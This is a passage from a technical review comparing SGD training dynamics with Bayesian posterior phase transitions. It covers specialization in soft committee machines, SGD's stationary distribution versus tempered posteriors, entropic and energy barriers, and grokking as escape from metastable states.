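These transitions depend on sample size differently from those of the toy autoencoder. The critical sample size formula applies to a fixed network as n grows, whereas here N grows along with P, and the entropy takes the place of λ·log n. In the specialized phase, the two approaches give the same error when α is large. Biehl and colleagues' equation for Δ gives 1/(2α), although their paper prints 2/α. A regular model with NK parameters has λ = NK/2, and its expected excess loss, λ/(βP), is also 1/(2α). The free energy formula does not assign a λ to the unspecialized state, because that state is a saddle of the population loss.

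### Why some transitions are abrupt and others continuous

Expanding the free energy for small Δ explains the difference. In a very large network, the entropy lost per weight is about Δ²/2, while the gain in accuracy contributes αΔ³/(24π). The squared term is larger when Δ is small enough, so slight specialization raises the free energy at any α. The specialized state must therefore appear at a value of Δ away from zero, and the posterior jumps to it.

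At finite K, the gain also includes a small quadratic term, αΔ²/(8πK). This term equals the entropy loss at α = 4πK, where the unspecialized state disappears. For K = 2, swapping the large and small overlaps gives an equivalent student, so the free energy is the same for Δ and −Δ. It therefore has no cubic term, and the transition can be continuous.

ReLU networks lack the cubic term even when K is large. The leading term in the accuracy gain is αΔ²/(4π), which exceeds Δ²/2 once α > 2π. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025) reports a continuous transition at α = 2π when the teacher has far fewer units than inputs. If the number of teacher units is a sizeable fraction of N, the transition disappears and the error falls smoothly as data accumulate.

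That calculation relies on an approximation that is exact only for small β. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging the free energy over random datasets, to treat any β. The transition remained continuous, and the number of examples per weight at which it occurs is

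2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

This is about 1.8 for β = 5 and falls to about 0.57 as β grows. The derivation assumes that all copies of the system behave alike. Afanah and Rosenow leave open whether that assumption is stable, and they make no claim about training dynamics.

On the training side, *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions* (Citton, Richert and Biehl, 2024) extends Saad and Solla's equations to other activation functions. For two units and a teacher whose vectors differ in length, the transition came later with erf than with ReLU. In the posterior of a large network, the transition also comes later with erf, at α ≈ 69 compared with α ≈ 6.3 for ReLU. The settings differ, so the agreement is only rough.

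### Low noise

The labels in this model contain no noise, so a Bayesian who knew this would use a very large β. In *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik applied the replica method to erf networks with very many hidden units and found that the transition is abrupt at every β. In the limit of infinite β, the posterior jumps to perfect generalization at one example per weight.

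They also found that the unspecialized state remains a local minimum at every α. This agrees with the earlier limit of 4πK, which goes to infinity as K does.

A second transition occurs within the unspecialized state. For β = 100, at about 6.2 examples per weight, the training error jumps up slightly while the error on new inputs stays constant, so the test loss alone doesn't reveal the transition. Beyond that point, different samples from the unspecialized posterior start to agree on particular weights.

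### The two sides in the same units

To compare training with the posterior, we can divide the outputs by √K on both sides and count examples per weight. Because this makes the loss K times smaller, a learning rate η now corresponds to η/K in Saad and Solla's version. The posterior columns in this table have to be divided by β, and the training column by η:

| Hidden units | Specialized state takes over | Unspecialized state loses stability | Asymmetry grows by a factor of e in training |
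|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 46.6 | 62.8 | 34.4 |
| 100 | about 69 | about 1,257 | 631 |

The plateau's length is the last column multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which the asymmetry has to grow. If that logarithm is the same for every K, the plateau is about 18 times as long with 100 units as with 5. Over the same range, the critical sample size, where the free energies are equal, increases by a factor of only about 1.5, and the point where the unspecialized state loses stability increases by a factor of 20.

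If we calibrate a prediction of when the plateau ends at K = 5 and extrapolate to K = 100, using the critical sample size would put the end about 12 times too early, while using the loss of stability would give an error of less than 10%. This is our own comparison of the published formulas. The loss of stability gives the closer prediction because it and the end of the plateau both depend on how steeply the loss falls as the units begin to specialize, and that slope weakens as 1/K. The critical sample size depends on how good the specialized solution is, which doesn't affect a student that is still close to the saddle.

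Comparing training time with the posterior's number of examples also requires accounting for the number of inputs, N. With K = 10, η = 1 and a million inputs, the initial asymmetry is about 0.001, and training leaves the plateau after roughly 280 examples per weight. With 100 times as many inputs, it takes about 150 more examples per weight. The posterior's critical number of examples per weight does not depend on N once N is large, and is about 1 with noiseless labels. SGD therefore needs hundreds of times as many examples as the posterior, even though each training step here uses exactly one data point.

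The antecedent claim still holds for K of 3 or more, because at some sample size the specialized state's free energy falls below the unspecialized state's. For K = 2 and for ReLU networks, the posterior changes from unspecialized to specialized, but the two states never coexist as separate phases with equal free energy, so whether this change counts as an antecedent depends on the definition. If the teacher's vectors are equally long and at right angles, all the units specialize together, so this version of the model cannot test the order claim.

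### Are they the same phases?

The unspecialized states on the two sides also differ. In Saad and Solla's equations, the student's vectors can change length, and on the plateau their squared length falls to 1/(2K − 1). In the calculations of Biehl and colleagues, the vectors' length is fixed at 1, so each vector has a large random component that only adds error. For large K, and with outputs divided by √K, the error is 0.0075 on the training plateau and exactly twice that, 0.0150, in the unspecialized posterior.

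Letting the lengths vary in the posterior introduces new transitions. Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser, in *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, found that in the small-β limit the student's vectors then grow without bound unless weight decay (equivalent to a Gaussian prior) limits their length. For very large K and very weak weight decay, the posterior first moves from long unspecialized vectors to short unspecialized ones at α ≈ 22, and specializes only at α ≈ 88. The critical value of 69.1 therefore results partly from fixing the student's vector lengths to match the teacher's.

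Applying the same constraint on both sides gives better agreement. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik trained networks with 10 hidden units and 150 inputs on a fixed set of 7,500 examples, and rescaled every student vector to the required length after each SGD step. They recorded the training and test errors on each plateau for learning rates from 0.1 to 4. At small and moderate learning rates, the pairs of errors lay close to the curves that theory predicts for specialized and unspecialized students. Above a learning rate of about 2, some plateaus had a much higher test error than predicted.

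This supports the claim that training and the posterior share critical points. It doesn't test the timing, because the predicted curves leave out β and include both stable and unstable states. Ahr and colleagues could not find a relation between β and the learning rate, and they warn against expecting the location of the transition to carry over to SGD.

### Telling a saddle from a metastable state

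A loss curve looks the same whether a run stays near a saddle for a while or is trapped in a metastable phase. In both cases, the loss is flat and then drops. The two-unit network has a plateau in training even though its posterior has no metastable state, so a plateau followed by a sudden drop is not evidence of an abrupt Bayesian transition.

With three or more units, the unspecialized student is a saddle of the loss, but it can also be a local minimum of the free energy when noise spreads the weights out, because many more weight settings are unspecialized than specialized. The amount of noise determines which description applies to a run.

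Noise helps the student leave the saddle, but in the metastable case it keeps the student unspecialized. A noiseless run that starts exactly at the saddle stays there, and a little noise provides the asymmetry it needs to leave. In the metastable case, reducing the noise raises β and therefore α, which lowers the barrier. If the barrier were in the loss itself, as between two separate minima, more noise would instead help the student cross it. At a constant noise level, the student can leave the metastable state only through a rare fluctuation. From the large-K formulas, we calculate a barrier of about 0.028 per weight at α = 69. For 1,500 weights that is about 42, so students at the top of the barrier are about e⁴² times less probable than unspecialized ones.

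The length of a saddle plateau varies only gradually with the starting point, but a metastable state has a threshold. At α = 69, a large network tends to return to zero if its initial Δ is well below about 0.43, and to specialize without a plateau if its initial Δ is well above that. Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser observed this kind of dependence on the starting point in simulations of a single unit with 100 inputs and weak weight decay. Over a range of α, the unit settled into a state with long or short vectors depending on the length it started with.

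Adding examples to a fixed training set barely changes a saddle of the population loss. Once the set is large enough for the training loss to resemble the population loss, the plateau lasts about the same number of steps however many examples are added. In the metastable case, more data at the same β lowers the barrier. In a large network, raising α from 69 to 100 reduces it from about 0.028 to 0.012 per weight. With five hidden units, raising α from 50 to 65 removes the barrier, and a student that would have stayed unspecialized for a very long time starts to specialize at once.

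## What distribution SGD settles into

To judge whether a training run could be stuck in a metastable phase, we need to know its inverse temperature β. Ahr and colleagues could not relate β to the learning rate in soft committee machines, but the two are related near a simple minimum of the loss. Deriving this relation also shows when SGD has no single β.

### Near a simple minimum

SGD with a constant learning rate η keeps fluctuating around a minimum. The gradient pulls the parameters toward the minimum, the random choice of batches pushes them away, and the two effects eventually balance.

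Let w be the distance from the minimum along a direction with curvature a, so that the loss is aw²/2 above its lowest value. At the minimum, the gradients of single examples average to zero, but they vary from one example to the next with some variance c. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces this variance to c/B. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηa and adds noise with variance η²c/B, so the variance V of w settles where

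V = (1 − ηa)²·V + η²·c/B.

For small ηa, this gives V = ηc/(2aB).

If the prior is roughly flat near the minimum, the tempered posterior there is proportional to exp(−nβ·aw²/2), a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβa). The two variances are equal if

nβ = 2B/(ηc).

We can call the right-hand side SGD's effective sample size. For example, with η = 0.02, B = 10 and c = 1, SGD spreads out as widely as a posterior given 1,000 data points. In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) also treat sample size as an inverse temperature. They call this a "pattern matching exercise" between statistics and thermodynamics.

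Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the result for any number of directions. Let A be the matrix of curvatures, C the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, and Σ the covariance matrix of the weights once SGD has settled. Then

ΣA + AΣ = (η/B)·C.

A tempered posterior has Σ = A⁻¹/(nβ), which makes the left-hand side 2/(nβ) times the identity matrix. SGD therefore samples a tempered posterior only if the gradient noise is isotropic, meaning it has the same variance in every direction. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, report a similar relation between the curvature, the noise and the weight covariance late in training.

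The derivation assumes small steps, Gaussian noise that is constant near the minimum, and a quadratic loss with positive curvature in every direction. When Mandt and colleagues ran SGD on a linear regression for wine quality, the measured covariance closely matched the prediction. They also showed that momentum changes the scale of the covariance but not its shape. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, the effective sample size is ten times smaller than without momentum.

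Neither the number of training steps nor n appears in 2B/(ηc). If c stays the same, a run at a constant learning rate has the same effective sample size throughout, so its noise can't produce the growing n that the clock claim requires. The effective sample size would change only if η or B changed, for example under a learning-rate schedule.

Solving for β gives β = 2B/(ηnc), so if n doubles, the batch size must also double to keep β constant. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) arrived at a similar rule by defining a noise scale of about ηn/B. They argued that test accuracy is highest at some intermediate noise scale, so the best batch size should be proportional to both the learning rate and the size of the training set. They tested this by training a network with 800 hidden units on handwritten digits. The best batch size was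 proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and to the size of the training set once it exceeded about 20,000 examples.

These experiments show that the ratio ηn/B matters, but not that SGD samples a posterior. Any theory in which a moderate amount of noise is best for accuracy would predict the same scaling. Smith and Le themselves note that small-batch noise is not isotropic and depends on the parameters.

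### Two directions with unequal noise

A model that reproduces the true distribution exactly has C = A at its best parameters, so the noise is greatest where the loss is steepest. Suppose such a model has one steep direction and one flat direction, with n = 1,000 and B = 10. Mandt and colleagues give a formula for the constant learning rate that brings SGD closest to the untempered posterior, and here it gives η = 0.0396. We calculated the rest of this table from the formulas above:

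| | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature and noise variance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the weight under SGD | 0.00198 | 0.00198 |
| Variance of the weight in the posterior | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Effective sample size | 505 | 50,500 |

SGD spreads equally in both directions, whereas the posterior has 100 times as much variance in the flat direction as in the other, so no single temperature would make the two distributions match. The critical sample size of 1,457 from the first worked example lies between the two effective sample sizes, so we could not tell which side of such a transition this run is on.

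Both distributions have an average loss 0.001 above the minimum, but SGD gets 99% of this excess from the steep direction, while the posterior gets half from each direction. The average loss therefore doesn't reveal this difference. Multiplying 0.001 by n gives 1, which is the correct learning coefficient for two quadratic directions, but the match is a coincidence of the chosen learning rate, since halving η would halve the result.

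In principle, we can correct the mismatch by giving each direction its own learning rate, 2B/(nc), which is 0.02 for the steep direction and 2 for the flat one. Mandt and colleagues proved more generally that, under their assumptions, multiplying the gradient by (2B/n)·C⁻¹ makes SGD sample the exact posterior. Optimizers such as AdaGrad divide the gradient by a quantity closer to the square root of c, which in this example would reduce the ratio of the effective sample sizes from 100 to 10.

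The full correction requires C to be invertible. A covariance matrix computed from n examples has rank at most n − 1, so C has no inverse in a network with more weights than training examples. The measured rank is often very low. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) reports ranks between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights in small image classifiers. SGD has essentially no noise in the remaining directions, so it can't match the posterior there.

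SGLD has a milder form of the same problem. It adds isotropic Gaussian noise, but the noise from the batches remains. Mandt and colleagues showed that SGLD therefore overestimates the width of the posterior at any constant step size. The error disappears as the step size shrinks, but the sampler also slows down.

### Circulation

In the two-direction example, the noise in one direction is independent of the noise in the other. If the noise is correlated between the directions, the weights also tend to circulate. Suppose a random push to the right usually comes with a push upwards, and the loss is steeper horizontally than vertically. After such a push, the weights return quickly to the vertical centre line and then drift slowly down. A push to the left and downwards produces the same rotation, so the path turns anticlockwise on average, even after the distribution of the weights has stopped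 changing.

Chaudhari and Soatto study this effect in general. They write the distribution that SGD settles into as proportional to exp(−βΦ) and prove that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is isotropic. Otherwise, the most likely weights are not at the critical points of the loss, and the gap grows with η/B. This is a problem for the claim that training and the posterior share critical points, at least at high learning rates or with small batches. They also give a two-dimensional example in which SGD circles a saddle indefinitely, but they chose the forces by hand to produce this behaviour, so it shows only that circling is possible.

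Some samplers add a rotating force because it speeds up exploration without changing the distribution, so circulation alone does not mean that the distribution is wrong. The obstacle to reading SGD as Bayesian is that Φ differs from the loss.

Chaudhari and Soatto looked for circulation by training a small network for 100,000 epochs and discarding the first 1,000. The weight changes had slow periodic components, and the weights stayed correlated with their earlier values over very long intervals. But slow relaxation in a flat direction also produces long correlations. In the example above, most of a displacement decays in about 25 steps in the steep direction and about 2,500 in the flat one, without any circulation. The gradient of the full loss also shrank by about a factor of three during the experiment, so the run may not have settled. A more specific test would compare the correlation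 between weight 1 now and weight 2 later with the correlation between weight 2 now and weight 1 later. Without circulation, the two are equal once the run has settled.

### Slow diffusion in degenerate regions

At degenerate minima, some directions have no curvature. The formula V = ηc/(2aB) then gives an infinite variance, because nothing pulls the weight back.

The noise can also vary along a flat valley, and SGD stays longer where the noise is weaker because its random steps are smaller there. If the noise variance is 1 in one half of a closed flat valley and 4 in the other, SGD eventually spends 80% of its time in the half with less noise. If the valley is equally wide throughout and the prior is flat, the posterior assigns 50% to each half.

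Hennick and De Baerdemacker model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where the pores are regions of low loss. In open space, the distance a randomly moving particle covers grows as the square root of time. In their model, the distance grows as t to the power d/(2λ), where d, the spectral dimension, measures how quickly SGD reaches new parts of the low-loss region. If d is less than λ, the weights spread more slowly than in ordinary diffusion.

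From this they derive an effective diffusion coefficient

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d),

where ξ is the length scale over which they average the fine structure of the loss. Within a region where λ, and therefore D, is roughly constant, the steady state is proportional to exp(−L/D), in units where the strength of the pull towards low loss is 1. This is a tempered posterior with nβ = 1/D, so each region has its own temperature, which depends on its LLC.

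The choice of ξ determines which regions are hotter. Suppose d = 10 and two regions have λ = 15 and λ = 20. With ξ = 2, their diffusion coefficients are 0.5 and 0.25, so the region with the lower λ is hotter. With ξ = 0.5, the coefficients are 2 and 4, so the region with the higher λ is hotter. Hennick and De Baerdemacker write that a low LLC means a higher diffusion coefficient, but their test uses ξ = 0.5, where the formula implies the opposite.

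Their treatment of unequal noise is also incomplete. They replace the full noise matrix with a single number, arguing that the difference between the two becomes arbitrarily small at low learning rates or with large batches. But the noise shrinks at the same rate, so the ratios of noise between directions do not change. In the two-direction example, the noise variances differ by a factor of 100 at every learning rate.

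### Testing the tempered posterior

Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 small ReLU networks from different random starting points to separate two interlocking half-moons of data points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the share of SGD solutions in each cluster with the share of samples from SGLD, which stood in for the posterior. SGD favoured one cluster more than SGLD did. After they corrected for the temperature of each cluster, the two distributions were very similar, with a KL divergence of 0.009, which is about the divergence between a 50:50 split and a 57:43 split.

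Several features of the test make this agreement less impressive:

- They chose ξ by comparing how well different values fitted the SGD distribution. The fewer clusters there are, the more disagreement a single fitted constant can absorb.
- They started the SGLD chains from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest LLC. This suits a theory of local posteriors, but the sampler was unlikely to find regions that SGD had missed.
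- Each SGD run lasted 200 epochs of four batches, or 800 steps, which is short for a test of long-run behaviour.
- The theory describes how SGD spreads out within a region of constant λ. The shares of different clusters also depend on where the runs started and how they moved between regions, which the local result does not cover.

A stronger test would fix ξ on one dataset, predict the shares on another, and start the sampler independently of SGD.

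Their diffusion measurements provide only limited support. When three small language models were trained further on their original data, their distance from the starting weights grew as a power of time, with exponents between 0.32 and 0.49. The power law explained 98% of the variation. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d by multiplying the measured exponent by 2λ, so the fit would be equally good for any value of λ. Slower spreading doesn't require a porous landscape either, since weights in an ordinary bowl also slow down as they approach its walls.

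The distance from the starting point kept growing, which also suggests that the weights had not reached a steady state. In a steady state confined to one region, that distance eventually stops growing.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker state that their theory assumes large batches and an approximate local steady state, does not cover Adam, and leaves open how long SGD takes to reach equilibrium. Their ICLR 2026 conference abstract applies the result to "vanilla SGD" and to a steady state "if it exists". They also expect λ to be roughly constant only away from phase transitions. The theory could therefore describe a plateau but not the drop that ends it.

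### Moving along a set of equally good solutions

In August 2026, Martin Larsson, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, proved a more general result about degenerate minima. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* studies gradient descent with isotropic noise, starting on the set of parameters with zero loss. As the pull towards low loss becomes very strong, the parameters can move only within this set. The theorem divides the set into parts with different LLCs and identifies a limiting random motion for each part.

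The loss w₁⁴·w₂², which is zero on both axes, shows the mechanism. Away from the point where the axes cross, the local learning coefficient is 1/2 on the w₁-axis and 1/4 on the w₂-axis. The strip of low-loss parameters around the w₁-axis has a width proportional to 1/w₁², so it widens towards the crossing. Random motion tends to carry the parameters into the wider part, giving an average drift of −2/w₁, which grows without limit near the crossing. The parameters reach the crossing, move onto the w₂-axis and stay there.

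The limiting motion generally goes from less singular parts of the zero-loss set to more singular ones, which suggests that the path ends in the most singular part it can reach without leaving the set. This could explain the slow fall in the estimated learning coefficient that Elliott and colleagues saw within the last phase. It does not explain transitions in which the loss falls and λ rises, because the loss is constant on the set.

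The theorem does not apply directly to most SGD training. It requires a smooth (analytic) loss, which rules out ReLU networks, and isotropic noise. It uses the loss on a fixed sample, whereas the free energy formula uses the λ of the population loss. It proves that certain mathematical descriptions of the motion converge, but not that the random path itself converges to the proposed limit.

### Comparing functions instead of weights

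Many different weights produce the same function, so SGD might arrive at functions in Bayesian proportions even if its weights do not follow the posterior. To test this, Mingard and colleagues estimated the probability that SGD, after training to zero error, ends at a particular function, and compared it with the Bayesian probability of that function given zero training error. The two correlated strongly across several standard architectures and datasets, and a tiny fraction of the possible functions accounted for most of the probability in both.

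Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" and is not the main reason that neural networks prefer simple functions. They also find smaller differences that depend on the optimizer. The later half-moon experiment is a partial test of this conclusion because it uses clusters of solutions instead of individual functions. In that experiment, SGD and the sampler clearly differed before the temperature correction.

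The agreement on functions is good evidence that SGD is related to Bayesian inference, but it provides little evidence about the stages of training. Every function in the comparison fits the training data perfectly, so their Bayesian probabilities differ only because their prior probabilities differ. A Bayesian transition depends on a trade-off between fit and complexity, which disappears when all the functions fit equally well. Testing whether SGD follows this trade-off would require comparing functions with different training errors at several sample sizes.

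Locating a transition also requires more precision than a strong correlation provides. In the toy autoencoder, if the odds of the 5-gon against the 6-gon under SGD differed from the posterior odds by a factor of ten, that would equal a free energy difference of 2.3, which is enough to move the point where their free energies cross by more than 100 data points.

### Mixing within a stage

Mandt and colleagues divide SGD training into an early search phase, a fairly direct approach to a minimum, and a final phase in which SGD samples its stationary distribution. They say their assumptions often fail in the search phase. A network that moves through several plateaus is still searching, so their theory of the final phase does not apply to the whole run.

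The antecedent claim does not require SGD to sample anything. But free energy can explain a transition only if the volume around a solution influences SGD, and that requires SGD to have time to explore the volume.

This suggests a weaker condition than sampling the full posterior, which is that SGD mixes quickly within a phase and moves slowly between phases. SGD has mixed once the distribution of its position no longer depends on where it entered the phase. If this happens long before SGD leaves the phase, it has a local steady state on that plateau. This steady state is a tempered posterior restricted to the phase only if the noise is also close to isotropic. The condition does not specify why movement between phases is slow, which could be due to a barrier, for example.

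A rough calculation shows that the condition is demanding. In a direction with curvature a, most of the effect of a displacement fades after about 1/(ηa) steps, during which SGD processes B/(ηa) examples. If the noise variance equals the curvature, this is half the effective sample size. SGD therefore has to process at least thousands of examples within a phase before it can behave like a posterior based on thousands of data points. Mandt and colleagues argue that, when sampling at the temperature of the actual posterior, no method of this kind can produce more than one independent sample per pass through the data. A network that sees each example only once could not mix at that temperature, even on a simple bowl-shaped loss.

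SGD mixes most slowly in flat directions. On a plateau of 1,000 steps, the run in the two-direction example would mix thoroughly in the steep direction, but its position in the flat direction would still depend mostly on where it started. The large flat regions that make a phase likely in the posterior may therefore have little influence on SGD, because it leaves before exploring them.

A tester can check for mixing by copying the network during a plateau:

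1. Take checkpoints from several independent runs that are in the same phase.
2. From each checkpoint, start many copies with different batch orders and the same constant learning rate.
3. Measure order parameters in every copy until it leaves the phase.
4. Compare the differences between checkpoints with the differences among copies of the same checkpoint.

If the run mixes, the distribution of the copies stops depending on their starting checkpoint well before most of them leave the phase. The order parameters should not change under symmetries such as rotating a polygon, because the weights can drift along these indefinitely without changing phase. They should include quantities that vary along the other flat directions, since the loss can settle while the weights are still moving along them.

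The copies' exit times provide a second check. If the copies have lost their memory and leave through rare random events, the chance of leaving is the same at every step, and the standard deviation of the exit times equals their mean. Exit times from a saddle vary much less. If the distance v in the first saddle example starts at a random Gaussian value with standard deviation 0.001, the exit takes about 760 steps on average, with a standard deviation of only about 110. A spread this narrow would be strong evidence against memoryless exits, but a large spread wouldn't prove that the run has mixed in every direction.

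Finally, the tester must check which distribution the copies settle into. Near a simple minimum, the curvature multiplied by the variance of the weight should be the same in every direction. In the two-direction example, the products differ by a factor of 100, so SGD would fail this check even after it mixed fully. At a degenerate minimum, the tester can instead compare the copies with SGLD chains that start from the same checkpoints and stay within the phase. The tester should set the temperature from the measured gradient noise, because fitting it to the result would allow the same freedom that weakens the half-moon test.

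## When training misses the phase the posterior prefers

The posterior of the toy autoencoder favoured the 6-gon at n = 1,000, but no recorded training run reached it. Free energy determines where a sampler spends its time in the long run, but not how long it takes to get there. Physicists call it kinetic trapping when a system stays in a worse state because it can't reach the better one in the time available. A missing transition may therefore mean that training doesn't follow the posterior, or only that the run was too short.

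### How long an escape takes

Suppose a run sits at a local minimum and can leave only by crossing a ridge. The barrier ΔL is the loss at the lowest point of the ridge, which is a saddle, minus the loss at the minimum. If the noise is equally strong everywhere and in every direction, the run visits parameters in proportion to exp(−L/T), where T is the temperature. It is therefore rarely at the top of the ridge, and the average time to escape is proportional to

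exp(ΔL/T).

This is the Arrhenius law from chemistry, and it holds when T is much smaller than ΔL. With a barrier of 0.01 and a temperature of 0.001, the factor is about 22,000. Halving the temperature raises it to about 490 million. The escape time is this factor times a basic time that depends on the curvature at the minimum and at the saddle. In one dimension, with both curvatures of magnitude 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the basic time is about 630 steps, so escape at a temperature of 0.001 takes about 14 million steps.

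A posterior based on n data points has a temperature of 1/n in these units, so the two cases also describe a sampler at n = 1,000 and n = 2,000. More data can make a phase both more probable and harder to reach. In the first worked example, phases A and B tie at n = 1,457. If the ridge between them is 0.01 above A, the factor is about 2 million at the tie and about 10 trillion at n = 3,000. SGD's temperature depends on the learning rate and batch size instead, so adding data doesn't trap it in the same way.

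### Barriers without a rise in loss

A run can also get stuck where the loss is flat, if the only way out is narrow. Such a narrow exit is called an entropic barrier. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) illustrates it with the loss g(y)·x²/2. The loss is zero everywhere along the line x = 0, which is the floor of a valley, and g(y) sets how steep the valley's walls are at position y.

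Noise keeps pushing x off the floor, with variance T/g(y). Away from the floor, the loss slopes towards places where the walls are less steep, so on average the run drifts there. Averaging over x gives y an effective potential of (T/2)·log g(y). (The published formula is T·log g(y), which leaves out the ½ in the loss.)

Every steep direction adds such a term. If the walls are four times as steep at the narrowest point in ten directions, the effective barrier is about 6.9T, which multiplies the escape time by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The temperature cancels out of this factor. Cooling only slows the movement along the valley, so halving T doubles the escape time, rather than multiplying it by 22,000 as in the earlier example.

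Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks separately, then found a low-loss path between the two solutions. The loss along the path was often lower than at its ends, but the curvature rose sharply in the middle. When they started networks on the path and constrained SGD to stay on it, the networks drifted back to the nearer end, even where this raised the loss. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected of a force caused by noise.

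The experiment is good evidence that the force exists, but weaker evidence that it traps ordinary training. Without the constraint, SGD left the path and moved in other directions, where there may be a wider way out.

### How uneven noise changes the law

SGD's noise is not equally strong everywhere. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, show that for squared error it is roughly proportional to the loss itself, because each example's gradient is proportional to its error. A run at low loss therefore gets weaker kicks. They derive an escape time proportional to

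(loss at the saddle / loss at the minimum)^(B/(ηh) + 1 − k/2),

where B is the batch size, η the learning rate, h the curvature at the minimum along the exit direction, and k the number of steep directions.

The factor now depends on the ratio of the losses rather than their difference. With an exponent of 20, climbing from a loss of 0.02 to 0.03 gives a factor of about 3,300, but climbing from 0.10 to 0.11 gives only 6.7. Both climbs are 0.01, so the Arrhenius law would give them the same factor. Under SGD, a plateau late in training, when the loss is lower, can therefore last far longer than an early one with the same barrier.

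If the loss is flat in all but the k steep directions, the learning coefficient is k/2. Other things being equal, SGD then leaves minima with a high learning coefficient sooner. The posterior also gives these minima less weight, but the two effects differ in size. The derivation assumes that the noise is weak and that the run moves only in the steep directions.

Uneven noise can even make an escape impossible. In *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2023) studied deep linear networks with weight decay and at least three weight matrices, trained on matrix completion (filling in a table of numbers from some of its entries). They proved that if the weight decay and learning rate are small enough, SGD can jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one but never back. When a mode's weights are close to zero in every layer, its gradient is tiny on every example,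 so weight decay outweighs the gradient from any batch. A sampler with added Gaussian noise would eventually cross in both directions.

So if the posterior prefers the higher rank, such a run will miss it however long it lasts.

### Why the order of limits matters

If two equally wide minima differ in loss by 0.001 and the barrier between them is 0.01 above the worse one, a sampler at a temperature of 0.001 spends 2.7 times as long in the better minimum, and the escape factor is 22,000. At a temperature of 0.0001, it spends 22,000 times as long there, but the escape factor is about 10⁴³.

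The sampler ends in the better minimum if we let time go to infinity and then remove the noise. If we remove the noise first, it stays where it started, however long it runs. The usual Bayesian calculation takes the infinite-time limit first, but training with little noise is closer to removing the noise first.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* discusses this problem for a small attention network. The network receives sequences of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of five and has to output the preceding token at each position. This copying is the first half of an induction head, a circuit that language models use to continue repeated patterns. The theory averages over the weights to obtain a posterior over attention patterns. Two order parameters measure how evenly a pattern attends to the whole sequence and how strongly it attends to the previous token.

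The predictions depend on the type of attention:

- Softmax attention, the standard kind, makes the attention weights at each position sum to one. Uniform attention and copying are separate minima of the free energy, and they tie at about 300 training sequences, where the posterior jumps to copying.
- Linear attention omits that normalisation. Uniform attention emerges continuously from about 23 sequences, and copying takes over gradually around 322.

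To test this, the authors trained ten networks with Adam at each of 14 training-set sizes between 1 and 800. The final order parameters agreed closely with the theory. The authors attribute this agreement to excluding stuck runs, but runs got stuck only with linear attention.

With softmax attention, every run reached the best minimum. This is surprising because, with an abrupt transition, some runs just above 300 sequences might have stayed at uniform attention. The likely reason is that the barrier appears only after averaging over the weights, while Adam moves through the weights themselves. The paper notes that training paths don't follow the slope of the averaged landscape. So a barrier between two phases of the posterior is not enough to predict that training will get stuck.

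The paper also compares the theory with SGLD, but the SGLD runs started where Adam had finished, so they do not independently show that a sampler would find the same phase. Each point comes from a separate dataset, so the experiment tests where training ends as the amount of data increases, not the stages within a run.

### Grokking as escape

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs poorly on new data for a long time, and then improves suddenly. This looks like an escape from a metastable phase, and several papers from 2026 describe it that way.

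Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) built such traps deliberately in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained linear networks with three weight matrices, weight decay and two modes to learn. Zero is a local minimum for each mode in these networks, so a network can get stuck at rank 0 or rank 1. Training reached rank 2 in about 10 epochs from random weights, about 5,500 from a rank-1 solution, and more than 10,000 from rank 0.

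They then measured escape times from rank 1 at five learning rates, with 50 seeds each. The logarithm of the average escape time was nearly linear in one over the learning rate (R² = 0.991), as the Arrhenius law predicts if temperature is proportional to the learning rate.

The fit does not settle whether there is a barrier, because a lower learning rate also means smaller steps, which would slow the escape even without one. We calculated that, for the same five learning rates, an escape time inversely proportional to the learning rate would already give R² = 0.91.

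The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. By its formulas, the two solutions have equal regularised loss at a weight decay of about 0.295. At the stated weight decay of 0.32, the rank-1 solution has the lower loss, so the runs would be leaving the better state. A figure caption gives the weight decay as 0.03, where rank 2 is clearly better but the barrier is only about 0.00002. At 0.32, the formulas give a barrier of about 0.028, but the published value is 0.003 and the slope of the fit implies 0.15. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the higher value from the fit to the curvature of the network's other directions. But in the formula they use, those curvatures only multiply the escape time by a constant, which doesn't change the slope. An error in converting the learning rate to a temperature could explain the gap.

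The upward escapes are also hard to reconcile with Wang and Jacot's theorem. But the theorem gives no numerical limits for the weight decay and learning rate, so the experiments may fall outside the range where it applies.

The main weakness of this work as an account of ordinary grokking is that the networks got stuck only when Ersoy and Wiesner started them in the trap. They did produce a gap between training and test error by using only 25 training examples and again starting at rank 1, and both errors fell after about 1,500 epochs. But in typical grokking the training error is already close to zero during the plateau, and a linear network cannot reach such a low error on this noisy task.

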